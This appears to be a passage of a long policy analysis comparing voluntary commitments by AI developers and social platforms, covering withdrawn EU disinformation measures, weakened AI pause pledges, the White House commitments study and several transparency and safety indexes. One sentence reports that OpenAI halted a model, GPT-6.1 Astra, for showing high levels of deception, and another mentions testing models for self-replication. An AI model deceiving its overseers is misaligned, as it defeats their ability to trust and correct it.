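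The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, makes the best case for the accord. Companies can adapt their controls as the technology changes and choose an auditor without waiting for the government to license one. An audit may find a flaw before it harms anyone, and if something does go wrong, the record should help courts distinguish recklessness from an honest accident. Cato also argues that a public promise may be enforceable, because the FTC could act against a company that breaks it.

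That last argument depends heavily on how the promise is worded. It would be hard to prove that a company's controls were not "robust", and Cato itself asks who would decide, but it would be easy to prove that the company had not hired an auditor by 31 December. The December dates therefore strengthen Cato's case, at least for the steps they cover. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC, is also a vice chair of the government task force that agreed the dates, so the agency could hardly claim that it didn't know about them.

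Cato also has doubts, because a new developer that never signed would have no obligations and smaller companies had no say in rules that may eventually bind them. It adds that the government's powers are undefined, which could let officials punish companies with little justification.

Senator Elizabeth Warren called self-regulation "a recipe for disaster" (Common Dreams, 2026). Ben Buchanan, who helped write the 2023 commitments, told Sanger (2026) of the *New York Times* that the Biden administration knew in 2023 that pledges would not be enough and so followed them with an executive order, which Trump later overrode. Buchanan thinks AI's rapid progress has made the need for federal action even clearer. He is not hostile to the industry, having consulted for Anthropic and other AI companies.

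David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, replied to a different opponent that the accord was far better than waiting years for an international agreement. Buchanan was asking for federal action, which the accord does not rule out. Its signatories accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", so the disagreement is about whether to wait.

It is also unclear how much the accord changed. Sanger observes that many of the executives who attended were already taking the steps it describes, but also thinks it goes beyond the 2023 commitments because companies agreed to embed outside experts who could blow the whistle. The published wording of the third layer is weaker, since it mentions independent assessments by an auditor or evaluator, who need not work inside the company. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the signatories did not agree on a common auditor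 or testing method, so six clean audits might each mean something different.

### How platforms cut their promises by 31%

The EU code is the best place to count withdrawals, because platforms sign up to each measure separately. In January 2025, when the code was about to gain legal force, the Commission published updated lists of the measures Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok had agreed to. Democracy Reporting International's *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation* compared these with the lists from 2022. The organisation promotes democracy and has signed the code.

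It counted 132 available measures rather than 128, because four commitments have no measures under them and it treated each of these as one. It then added up the subscriptions of 11 services. Grouping its figures by owner gives this result:

| Company | Services | Measures, 2022 | Measures, 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | LinkedIn, Bing Search, Microsoft Advertising | 223 | 101 | −55% |
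| TikTok | TikTok | 114 | 72 | −37% |
| Google | YouTube, Google Search, Google Advertising | 216 | 155 | −28% |
| Meta | Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp, Messenger | 292 | 253 | −13% |
| Total | | 845 | 581 | −31% |

A second version of the count, in Democracy Reporting International's *Analysis of CoP Commitments*, has slightly different totals, 855 and 586, but the cut is still 31%.

The choice of which measures to count matters much more. Many measures are about running the code, such as attending the task-force or updating a shared website, and platforms kept most of these. Without them, the second version's totals fall from 490 to 273, a cut of 44%. By 2025, more than half of the remaining subscriptions were to these administrative measures.

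Platforms dropped 64% of the fact-checking measures they had accepted, the largest cut in any area. LinkedIn, Bing Search, YouTube and Google Search dropped all of theirs. Platforms also dropped 55% of their measures on political advertising and 52% of those on support for researchers. Every platform withdrew from a commitment to develop and fund an independent body that would help researchers obtain data.

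The companies gave reasons, though often thin ones. Google called the fact-checking measures neither "relevant, pertinent, nor practicable" for its services and said it offered users other tools, which it did not name. LinkedIn said fact-checking was out of proportion to the platform's risks, but in its own risk assessment it had rated election misinformation as likely and critical in severity, giving an overall risk of "high". Google, Microsoft and TikTok said the political advertising measures no longer applied to them because they banned such advertisements.

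The ban is a fair reason for dropping some of those measures, though Democracy Reporting International replies that platforms should still report how they enforce it. Also excluding political advertising from the count makes little difference, since platforms still cut the remaining measures by 41%.

Meta and TikTok both qualified the fact-checking promises they kept. Meta retained most of its measures but said it would keep them under review, having announced on 7 January that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States. TikTok kept some of its own only on condition that similar services did the same. A count of promises kept includes both companies' measures, although TikTok's could lapse as soon as Meta withdrew its own. TikTok's condition resembles the position of Maitland's worried managers, who would accept a restriction if their rivals did too.

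The 31% also excludes Twitter, which made the largest withdrawal by leaving the code in May 2023. If Twitter had originally subscribed to 78 measures, which was the average for the other services, including it would raise the overall cut to 37%. Any count that covers only the companies that stayed will understate how much an industry has withdrawn.

### Weakened pledges to pause

AI developers have no shared list of 128 measures to choose from, so nobody can calculate a comparable percentage for them. The most important change is to the promise to stop developing a model that proves too dangerous. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or eliminated earlier commitments of this kind. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that the reviewers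 called this "moving the goalposts".

Several of the reviewers are prominent advocates of stricter controls. "Weakened or eliminated" also covers very different changes. A company might delete a pledge, or it might make a change that is harder to see in a list of promises, such as raising the threshold that triggers the pledge or adding a condition about what its competitors do.

The Seoul wording, which all four companies accepted (Google DeepMind through Google), left room for any of these changes. A company that commits not to develop a model "if mitigations cannot be applied" decides for itself whether they can. The signatories also said that their approaches "may evolve", provided they publish the changes and their reasons. Rewriting a safety framework is therefore not automatically a breach. But the pledge has no exception for a company whose rivals continue development, so a company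 that adds one to its own framework has moved away from what it signed.

Anthropic's change is the easiest to date. In February 2026, the company dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, a decision that critics cited in a November statement reported in The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*. A unilateral pause is the largest sacrifice a developer can promise, since only that company stops while its competitors catch up or pull ahead, which helps to explain why such promises are fragile. It also means that the companies that made them in 2023 and 2024 either didn't expect to reach the thresholds soon or didn't consider how much they would be giving up.

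A count that gives every promise equal weight, like the one for the EU code, would not reflect how much each promise matters. If a developer made 50 promises and dropped only its pledge to pause, the count would show a cut of 2%.

### From a dropped promise to worse conduct

A company that withdraws a promise will sometimes behave worse, but there are at least three other possibilities.

A company that withdraws a promise may never have kept it. The European Fact-Checking Standards Network, whose members work with platforms and have a stake in the matter, called fulfilment of the 2022 commitments "shaky at best" in its *Statement on Platforms’ Reduced Commitments to the Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2025). Where a platform had done nothing about a measure, dropping it changed nothing for users and could even raise the share of promises the platform kept. A company that keeps 50 of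 100 promises and then drops 30 of the broken ones goes from 50% to 71% without keeping any more promises.

A company that withdraws a promise may have replaced it with something else. Democracy Reporting International expected Meta to review its European promises once it introduced Community Notes, a system in which users add context to each other's posts. Judging whether that is an adequate substitute requires evidence of its effects. EFCSN cites a 2024 study that found no evidence that the system had significantly reduced engagement with misleading posts on Twitter. Banning political advertisements could be stricter than labelling them, but only if the ban works, and political actors got around TikTok's ban during elections in Romania.

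A company may instead withdraw from a promise because it is about to be audited on it. The disinformation code became part of the DSA framework on 1 July 2025, according to its Transparency Centre. From then on, a platform with a negative finding in its yearly audit would have a month to respond. LinkedIn cited "auditing challenges" when it dropped measures on media literacy and safe design, complaining that the terms were too vague. If so, a company could withdraw from a measure to avoid an auditor's verdict on it, without changing what it does.

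Meta's services allow a rough test of whether the coming audits led companies to withdraw promises. WhatsApp and Messenger fall, in principle, outside the DSA's scope, so the audits gave Meta less reason to withdraw promises for them. Their subscriptions fell by 9%, compared with 15% for Facebook and Instagram. The difference is in the expected direction, but it is weak evidence because the two messaging services had only 67 subscriptions between them at the start and lost six. A new American administration hostile to European regulation also took office in the same month, which could explain the timing instead.

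The same motive may affect AI developers. Stelling and colleagues note that new legislation increasingly builds companies' safety frameworks into reporting requirements. A firm pledge to pause carried little legal risk when the framework was purely voluntary, but once the law requires a company to report against its own framework, its lawyers have a reason to soften the pledge, even if its engineers still intend to pause.

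A company's conduct can also differ from its written commitments. LinkedIn dropped its fact-checking promises after writing in its 2024 risk assessment that it worked with external fact-checkers. OpenAI was one of the four companies that the reviewers had criticised for weakening their pledges to pause, but in September 2026 it stopped work on a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because the model showed high levels of deception, Sanger reports. A firm pledge is still needed, because OpenAI was free to continue, and such a pledge is meant for occasions when a company has more to lose by stopping.

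The firmest inference from these withdrawals is that outsiders will have less information to tell whether these services behave worse from now on. Microsoft Advertising dropped a measure that let third parties audit its reports. Google Search and YouTube dropped the measure on publishing how their recommendation software works, and Bing Search dropped its promise to report on policies against manipulation with AI-generated content.

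## Checking companies' reports against their promises

The easiest way to check whether a company kept a promise is to read what it has published. Several groups of researchers have turned a code into a list of indicators, each of which is a single question about a company, and searched the signatories' documents for the answers. The resulting scores measure how well a company has documented its conduct, so a company can score well for detailed reports on work that achieves little and get no credit for good work it hasn't published.

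### Turning eight commitments into 30 indicators

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores the 16 companies that signed the White House commitments of 2023. Seven signed in July 2023, eight that September, and Apple in July 2024. The paper splits the eight commitments into 30 indicators, taking the wording of each from the commitments. The promise to publish reports about models became seven indicators, almost a quarter of the total score, while the promise to reward outsiders who report flaws became two.

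Each company scored 1 or 0 on each indicator, for 480 scores in all. A company scored 1 if, by the end of 2024, it had published enough to show that it had done what the indicator describes, and 0 otherwise. Wang and colleagues ignored leaks, press reports and outside analyses, partly so that each company could control its own score by deciding what to publish.

Two researchers scored every case separately, giving a source and a quotation each time, and the whole team then discussed the disagreements. The two had agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 76%. But about half of the final scores were 1s, so two people assigning 1s and 0s at random in that proportion would have agreed about half the time. Another team could well have scored many of the disputed cases differently.

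One indicator concerns insider threats, meaning employees who might steal or leak a model. The companies had promised "a robust insider threat detection program". To earn the point, a company had to have such a programme for its models or AI services. The scorers' findings on five companies show how they applied this rule:

| Company | Evidence | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its safety framework indicates that an insider risk programme exists | 1 |
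| Meta | It stated an intention to detect insider threats, without evidence that it had begun | 0 |
| Salesforce | It sells insider threat detection to customers, but did not clearly say that it protects its own AI this way | 0 |
| OpenAI | None found | 0 |
| Palantir | None needed, because the scorers did not consider it a developer of frontier models | 1 |

The scorers' rule leaves out the word "robust", which they could hardly have judged from public documents. The point they gave Anthropic therefore shows only that the company has told the public about a programme, not whether the programme would catch a thief. OpenAI may have had no programme, or an excellent one that it chose not to describe.

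### Early and late signatories

OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points, or 83%. Anthropic scored 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, and Amazon and Meta 67% each. Apple came last with 13%, and the average was 53%.

The companies that signed in July 2023 scored 69% on average, compared with 45% for those that signed in September. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices were closer to the commitments. That would fit the common pattern in which the firms that have to change least sign first. The study has no scores from before July 2023, so it cannot show whether signing changed anything.

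The date of signing may also matter less than it seems. Six of the seven early signatories belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of the most advanced models, and these six had the highest scores, averaging 74%. The seventh, Inflection, was not a member and scored 37%, below the average of the September group. Membership itself earned companies two of the 30 points, both for sharing information, but this explains at most 7 of the 34 percentage points between members and everyone else. The members were also mostly very large companies or specialists in advanced AI, with more staff to write reports and more reason to write them.

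### When silence scores zero

Companies scored lowest on the commitment to secure model weights. According to the study's abstract, they averaged 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. The study's tables show an average of 23% and ten zeros, because Palantir gets full marks by default in them. Without Palantir, the average would be 18%.

All three figures are low, but they do not show that most companies left their models unprotected, because a company could keep its promise to secure its weights without publishing how. Of the eight commitments, only the one on public reporting requires publication. Publishing details of who can access the weights and how the company monitors those people would also help a thief.

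Wang and colleagues accept that full openness could undermine security. But they argue that because at least one company earned each of the three points for weight security from public documents, the others could probably disclose more without harm. This is convincing for basic facts, such as whether a company has an insider threat programme, but less convincing for details that would show whether the programme works, since a thief would most want to know those. Researchers who rely on public documents therefore can't check such details, though an auditor bound by confidentiality could.

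The companies that scored zero also had very different amounts to protect. Meta scored zero on weight security, but anyone can download the weights of Llama 3.3, the model on which Wang and colleagues scored it. Stability AI also scored zero and releases model weights. The commitment covers unreleased weights, and both companies had weights to protect before release, but a theft would have harmed them less than it would harm a company that never releases its weights.

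Elsewhere the scoring was generous. Companies averaged 92% on marking AI-generated audio and images, their best result, but half of them earned all four points automatically because their main models produced neither. Removing the indicators that did not apply to a company, including Palantir's three on weight security, lowers the overall average from 53% to 49% and Inflection's score from 37% to 27%.

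Vague promises were a further problem, because the score depends heavily on whether the scorer accepts any reasonable step or insists on every element. All 16 companies earned the point for joining a forum on safety standards, because all of them belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. No company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI. Microsoft and OpenAI had launched a $2 million fund for AI education, but the scorers withheld OpenAI's point because the fund covered AI's capabilities and not its nature, limitations and impact.

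Meta earned the point for protecting children because it partners with two child protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues had decided to credit constructive steps even when a company's other conduct conflicted with them. But they doubt that such general commitments mean much.

Asking companies directly can reveal work they have not published. In 2024 Melissa Heikkilä of *MIT Technology Review* asked the seven original signatories what they had done about each commitment, and all but Inflection answered. Wang and colleagues say their findings largely agree with Heikkilä's. But the answers were self-reported, and companies can judge themselves too leniently. Meta claimed that publishing documents about its models met its promise to share information, but the scorers required it to share something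 that was not already public.

### Platforms' reports on a fixed template

Signatories of the EU's disinformation code did promise to publish reports, filling in a standard template with descriptions and figures for each measure. The largest platforms must do so every six months. A company that leaves an answer blank has therefore broken a promise, even if it carried out the measure, so it is much fairer to mark down a platform for not reporting than to mark down an AI developer for the same thing.

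Five companies published the first reports on this template in early 2023. Mündges and Park graded each measure in these reports 1 (poor), 2 (adequate) or 3 (good). Their coders also noted whether the written answer or the figures were incomplete. The results cover the code's first six sections but not the three about running the code.

| Company | Average grade | Measures with incomplete written answers | Measures with missing or unsuitable figures |
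|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2.1 | 44% | 53% |
| Meta | 2.0 | 52% | 65% |
| TikTok | 2.0 | 43% | 50% |
| Microsoft | 1.9 | 54% | 59% |
| Twitter | 1.0 | 100% | 100% |
| All five | 1.9 | 55% | 64% |
| Without Twitter | 2.0 | 49% | 58% |

Twitter submitted a largely empty report a few months before it left the code. That report accounts for 6 percentage points of each overall share, but the other four companies still left gaps in about half of their written answers. These percentages look worse than the grades because a measure counted as incomplete if the company omitted even one relevant aspect. The 55% is therefore the share of measures with any gap, and the share of information missing may have been much smaller.

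Some answers were off topic. For a measure on media literacy and critical thinking, Instagram described a campaign that taught young people about privacy settings and screen time. Some data was incomplete or poorly measured. Microsoft gave data on only four of 12 listed types of manipulation. It measured the use of fake followers by counting the fake accounts that followed someone, which would give far too low a figure because one fake account can follow hundreds of people.

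TikTok put fake accounts at 0.0067% of its monthly users, while Meta estimated about 5% for its own platforms, roughly 750 times TikTok's figure. Mündges and Park call TikTok's number implausibly low but did not investigate it.

The section on political advertising had the highest average grade, 2.2, and no missing figures, but three of the five companies had opted out of most of it, saying that they banned such advertisements. The coders did not grade a company on measures they agreed did not apply to it. This avoids the unearned points given in the White House study, but the highest average therefore comes mostly from the reports of two companies. The lowest average, 1.6, was for support to researchers, who are best placed to check everything else.

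Reports alone were not expected to be enough, so the code's signatories also promised to develop "structural indicators" to show whether the code was reducing the spread of disinformation. The first set was due within nine months of signing, but the working group responsible had no workable proposal by the deadline.

A fixed template lets outsiders follow the same figure from one report to the next. LinkedIn's first report listed 252 pieces of content that fact-checkers had reviewed. The number later fell to 146 and then, for the second half of 2024, to 106. AI developers have no common template, so outsiders can rarely track their safety work this way.

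### What researchers and fact-checkers thought

In *Implementing the EU Code of Practice on Disinformation*, Botan and Meyer (2025) combined grades for companies' reports with the opinions of people who work with the platforms, who can say whether a reported programme is useful. They worked for the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), an EU-funded network that studies disinformation. Pairs of reviewers graded four companies' reports for the first half of 2024 on eight of the code's 44 commitments, checking claims against outside sources where they could. They gave 12 grades of "low", 16 of "partial" and four of "high". Microsoft received "low" on all eight commitments, though Botan and Meyer say readers should consider this alongside the particular risks of its services.

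They also surveyed 91 experts in 25 countries. On researchers' access to public data, the experts' opinions differed sharply from the grades:

| Company | Grade for its report | Experts' overall rating | Research collaborations behind the rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Partial | Excellent | 17 |
| Google | Partial | Good | 7 |
| TikTok | High | Poor | 2 |
| Microsoft | Low | Very poor | 0 |

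TikTok had the best report because it published instructions for its data service and figures on applications from each EU country. But one researcher who used the service said its data did not match what researchers collected directly from the site. Meta's report was less detailed, but researchers found the company's tools useful. Anyone choosing a platform to study would have learned more from these researchers than from the reports.

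The survey is too small to settle much. TikTok's rating is based on only two collaborations, and Microsoft's "very poor" is based on none, so here too the scorers treated an absence of evidence as bad performance. That may be fair, because a data programme that no surveyed researcher has used is probably not much help, but it does not show that researchers had a bad experience with Microsoft. The experts were also affiliated with EDMO or worked with it, so they may not be typical of researchers in general.

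Fact-checkers have a further advantage over other reviewers, because they know whether a platform's reported partnerships exist. EFCSN's *The Moment of Truth for the Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2025) reports that YouTube once listed agreements with "EU-based" fact-checking organisations that worked in countries such as Myanmar, Brazil and Indonesia. Microsoft cited one agreement with the news agency AFP 41 times, presenting a subscription to AFP's fact-checking service as a programme that covered most of Europe. A reviewer who checked only whether the template was filled in might have given both companies good marks.

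After EFCSN objected, Microsoft's next report said that Bing had agreements with independent organisations, but did not name the organisations or say how many there were. The new report contained fewer misleading claims but was harder to check. Google and YouTube wrote "not subscribed" under fact-checking in their reports for the second half of 2024, although they did not withdraw from the fact-checking measures until January 2025.

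EFCSN's members have a financial interest in these judgments, since platforms pay some of them for fact-checking and the code calls for fair payment. EFCSN still criticises TikTok, which also pays for fact-checking, for using the results only in internal moderation, where users never see them. It calls Meta's programme "best-in-class in many respects". Meta reported that, after seeing a warning, Facebook users abandoned 47% of attempts to share posts rated false or misleading. This figure does not measure the warning's effect, because some users would have changed their minds anyway.

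Botan and Meyer gave Google "high" grades for working with fact-checkers and for using their work in its services. These grades are hard to reconcile with EFCSN's account, partly because they cover Google Search and YouTube together. EFCSN treats the two separately and finds that Search displayed fact-checks more than 120 million times every six months in the EU, while YouTube had made no effort to integrate them. Google announced in June 2025 that it would end the Search feature.

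Botan (2026), in *Accountability in name only*, has since graded Google only "partial" on the same two commitments. The notes beside the grades list almost the same evidence as in 2025, including Google's tests of its information panels and its funding of fact-checking. The survey results also cover the same number of agreements with each platform. The lower grades therefore probably reflect a stricter reading of the evidence and should not count as a decline in Google's conduct.

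Botan submitted this study in February 2026, before the platforms' newest reports appeared. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission announced signatories' first reports under Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2026) says they were announced on 24 March and cover July to December 2025. According to the European Commission, they are the platforms' first reports since the code became part of the DSA framework. Graders will have fewer measures to assess, because several services had already dropped all their fact-checking measures.

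### Why 53% and 1.9 out of 3 do not fit on one scale

It is tempting to turn the platforms' average grade of 1.9 into a percentage and set it beside the AI developers' 53%. There are two obvious ways to do this:

- 1.9 ÷ 3 = 63%, which puts the platforms ahead.
- (1.9 − 1) ÷ (3 − 1) = 45%, which puts the AI developers ahead.

The second calculation is better, because the first would give 33% to a company that got the lowest grade, 1, on every measure. But the second assumes that "adequate" lies exactly halfway between "poor" and "good", which the coders never claimed.

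Even with a perfect conversion, the same conduct would score differently in the two studies. Meta tested its AI models for a range of dangers, but Wang and colleagues found no evidence that it had tested whether the models could copy themselves. The commitment lists self-replication among the risks to cover, so Meta scored 0 on that indicator. A coder using the platform study's scale might have judged the same evidence adequate and given it a 2. A company whose answers were all good but incomplete could average 2 out of 3 in the platform study and 0% in Wang and colleagues' study.

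The promises differ as well. The platforms had agreed to report on measures they chose themselves, while Wang and colleagues applied the same 30 indicators to every AI company, most of them about things no company had promised to publish. The platforms' reports also date from early 2023, before the White House commitments existed.

Google, Meta and Microsoft appear in both studies, and comparing their rankings within each study avoids the problem of scale. Google ranked first of the three in both. Microsoft ranked second for its AI commitments and last for its platforms, though the three companies' platform grades differ by at most 0.2. If the difference is real, Microsoft documents its promises more fully for AI than for its platforms, and its AI score is a poor guide to how well it reports on LinkedIn.

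## Indexes that grade companies on transparency and safety

Studies of the White House and EU commitments scored companies using questions taken from texts that companies had signed. Index makers choose their own questions, so they can grade companies that have made no commitments and ask the same questions again a year or two later. But the scores then depend partly on the makers' views about what matters.

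### How researchers build an index

Building an index involves writing the indicators, gathering evidence on each company, weighting and combining the answers, and letting the companies respond. The best-documented example is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have published since 2023. A foundation model is a general-purpose AI model.

The most recent edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025), scores each company on 100 yes-or-no questions about what it discloses. Of these, 34 cover the resources that go into a model, such as data and computing power, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover how people use it and with what effects. Each "yes" earns one point, so topics with more questions count for more. Twelve questions deal with how a company acquires its training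 data and only one with protection for whistleblowers, so data acquisition counts twelve times as much as whistleblower protection.

Wan and colleagues contacted 23 companies, and seven agreed to complete a report covering all 100 indicators. The researchers wrote the reports for six others, using public documents that they and an AI agent found. On average, the agent found information that the human searchers had missed on 13 indicators per company, while the humans found information that the agent had missed on eight. A zero on an indicator can therefore mean that even careful searchers overlooked a document.

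Two people then scored each answer separately and agreed 89% of the time, a clear improvement on the 76% in the White House study.

Finally, the companies saw their draft scores and could object or publish more information. This raised the average score by 9.7 points and the score of the Israeli developer AI21 Labs by 19. The final scores of companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54, compared with 25 for the rest. Part of the gap exists because only the company can release new information. Another part probably reflects the other companies' general reluctance to disclose. On six indicators that anyone could check from a company's releases, such as whether it had published the model's weights, the report writers averaged 4.6 points and the others 3.5.

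### Small gains and the word "stagnation"

Ranking Digital Rights, a research and advocacy group whose funders include the Ford Foundation and the Omidyar Network, has graded technology companies since 2015. According to the group's *Executive Summary* (2025), the 2025 edition covers 14 companies and 43 services and assesses more than 300 aspects of their policies on corporate governance, freedom of expression and privacy. Microsoft came first with 50%, followed by Google's parent company Alphabet with 49% and Meta with 47% (Altiorem, *Ranking digital rights*). Amazon and the Russian company VK shared last place with 27%.

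Ranking Digital Rights kept the same indicators as in 2022, so it could measure change. *Score changes since 2022* (2025) shows that ten of the 13 companies assessed both times gained points, although the press release, *2025 RDR Index spotlights stagnation from Big Tech* (2025), emphasizes stagnation.

The American companies' scores changed little. Meta gained 0.9 points in three years and Amazon 1.17, while Apple lost 0.27. Microsoft was among the ten companies that improved, but by so little that its rounded score stayed at 50%. At its rate of progress over those three years, Meta would need about ten more years to reach 50%.

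The word also reflects a judgement about the level of the scores, since for the third time in a row no company had exceeded 50%. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Ranking Digital Rights 2022 Big Tech Scorecard evaluates 14 major digital platforms* (2022) records a similar verdict from the group that year, when the average "ticked up slightly" and the group called such progress "far from enough". An organisation that measures companies against a high standard will be disappointed by any small gain, so the changes in points are a better guide to the trend than the headline.

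The gains were largest in China. Alibaba improved most, and Baidu gained 4.43 points. Ranking Digital Rights attributes these improvements largely to a three-year government crackdown on the technology industry and to pressure from international investors, so they cannot be credited entirely to voluntary self-regulation. It is also unclear what the improvements changed in practice. Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent all still say nothing about government demands for user data or for the removal of content.

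X lost 14.62 points, the largest fall in the index's history. After Elon Musk bought the company, it eliminated its human rights team, stopped disclosing who oversees human rights questions, and published no transparency report in 2022 or 2023. It did publish one in September 2024, but the index covered only policies in effect by 1 August. Counting that report would presumably have reduced the loss, though X had also taken down many of its older ones. The same cut-off helped Meta, whose January 2025 decision to end fact-checking in the United States came before the index was published in April but too late to affect its score.

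Weighting affects these scores too, because a company's score is the average of its services' scores, and each service counts equally however many people use it. This probably explains why ByteDance, TikTok's owner, beat Google on freedom of expression even though YouTube scored higher than TikTok. YouTube publishes a good deal about the videos it restricts, but Google publishes much less about its other services, which lowers its average. TikTok did well because of its transparency reporting, as it did in the European Digital Media Observatory's study, where researchers were less impressed by its tools.

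An index this broad also hides changes that matter greatly to one group of users. YouTube removed "gender identity" from its hate speech policy in early 2025, which can hardly affect a score built from more than 300 aspects. The change would count for far more in the Social Media Safety Index published by GLAAD, an American LGBTQ advocacy organisation, which grades platforms only on policies that affect LGBTQ people. A narrow index is better for detecting such a change, but a platform could do well on it while failing to protect its users from fraud, so its grades do not measure safety in general.

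### Why the average for AI developers fell from 58 to 40

The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to just under 41 in 2025. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) presented the lower score as a decline in transparency but noted that the criteria had changed. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) repeated that transparency had declined.

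The companies had changed as well, and this accounts for most of the fall. Nine companies were in both editions. These are the scores of eight of them:

| Company | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 | +31 |
| Writer | 56 | 72 | +16 |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 | −2 |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | −5 |
| Google | 47 | 41 | −6 |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | −14 |
| Meta | 60 | 31 | −29 |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 | −37 |

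The ninth, AI21 Labs, lost fewer than ten points and finished on 66. The nine companies fell by five or six points on average, about a third of the 17-point drop in the overall average. The rest of the drop came from changes in which companies were included. The four newcomers (DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney) averaged 21.5, with xAI and Midjourney sharing last place on 14. The five companies that dropped out after 2024 had averaged more than 60.

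It is harder to say how much of the remaining five or six points is due to new questions and how much to new secrecy, because only nine of the 100 indicators stayed exactly the same, too few for a reliable comparison. Wan and colleagues adapted 36 from older ones and wrote 55 from scratch. Many became stricter. A developer could once earn a point for a loose description of what its model can do, but now has to list the abilities it trained for. A few became easier, since a company can now earn some points by explaining that a supplier holds the information and naming the supplier.

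Some of the secrecy is real. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed that it had trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models process), and OpenAI named Microsoft as its provider of computing power. Neither company disclosed the equivalent information about its newer model in 2025. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4. Mistral's score, however, fell partly because of a commercial decision. Its flagship model in 2024 was free to download, but the model that Wan and colleagues graded in 2025 was not.

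The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). This is one sign of retreat that does not depend on the wording of any indicator. The list of companies contacted had also changed, so the figure exaggerates the retreat, but two of the nine returning companies stopped writing their own reports.

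IBM's 95 is the highest score in the index's history, and IBM alone disclosed enough for outsiders to reconstruct its training data. But IBM and the other two top scorers sell mainly to businesses, which want to know what they are buying. The wish to attract these customers may have been enough to produce much of this openness, even without pressure to self-regulate. IBM also had less to hide from competitors. It put the total cost of its model at about $10 million, and Wan and colleagues observe that developers are most secretive about the models thought to have used the most computing power.

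The index has led some companies to disclose more. In the White House study, most signatories had published nothing about protecting model weights from theft. Eight of the 13 companies in the 2025 index now disclose some of their security measures, and Wan and colleagues attribute part of the difference to disclosures that companies made for the index. This supports the earlier argument that companies could safely disclose more.

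Disclosure about training data has been slower to improve. It was among the weakest topics in all three editions, and Wan and colleagues expected improvement from the EU's AI Act, which requires developers to publish a summary of the data they use. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found in March 2026 that OpenAI, Google and xAI had still not published theirs, although small open-source teams had done so. Penalties for breaking this part of the Act began only in August 2026.

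### Experts who choose their own weights

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) tries to judge how good companies' safety work is, which is not the main focus of either of the previous two indexes. The institute's staff gathered evidence on nine companies and 37 indicators up to 3 June 2026 and gave it to seven outside experts. The experts graded companies on whole domains, from A+ (4.3) to F (0), and each decided how much weight to give the indicators within a domain. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each domain and then averaged the six domain scores.

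| Company | Score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B− | B− | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B− |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D | C− | B− |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D− | C− | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | C− | D− | F | F | D |
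| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F | C− | D− | F | D− | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | D− | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D− | F | F | F | D− |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | D− |

Expert reviewers can consider details that yes-or-no questions miss. For instance, reviewers noticed that OpenAI's leadership can override its safety advisers, and that outsiders finished testing its model only after staff had been using it widely for some time. OpenAI would probably have received credit on a checklist for having advisers and inviting outside testers.

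Outsiders cannot check how consistent the experts were, because the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. Not every expert graded every domain, either. Small changes between editions therefore mean very little. The table shows that OpenAI fell from a C+ in the previous edition to a C, but its score of 2.28 is only 0.02 short of a C+. Between the two editions, one reviewer joined the panel and the institute added two indicators, on military use and on major safety incidents.

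The institute also takes a side in the debate. It regards advanced AI as a possible threat to human survival, and in October 2025 it organised a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until there is broad scientific agreement that this can be done safely. Some of its reviewers hold similar views. David Krueger, one of the seven, calls the companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous".

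This position influences the choice of questions in at least three places. A whole domain, "existential safety", assesses plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. It makes up a sixth of the final score, although the institute acknowledges that the leading governance frameworks do not explicitly cover such plans. Endorsing the superintelligence statement is an indicator, and so is a company leader's willingness to speak publicly about catastrophic risk. Reviewers marked down Mistral partly because its leaders play down such risk. That is unfair if the leaders are right about the risk, because it lowers the company's score for an accurate view.

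Another indicator rewards companies for answering the institute's own survey. If each indicator counted equally within its domain, the survey and the superintelligence statement would together be worth at most 0.14 points. That is too little to affect the leaders, but it could easily have decided fifth place, where Z.ai, which answered the survey, finished 0.01 points ahead of Alibaba Cloud, which did not. The five companies that answered also have the five highest scores. As with the transparency index, it's difficult to tell how much of this is because cooperation raised the scores and how much is because better companies were more willing to cooperate.

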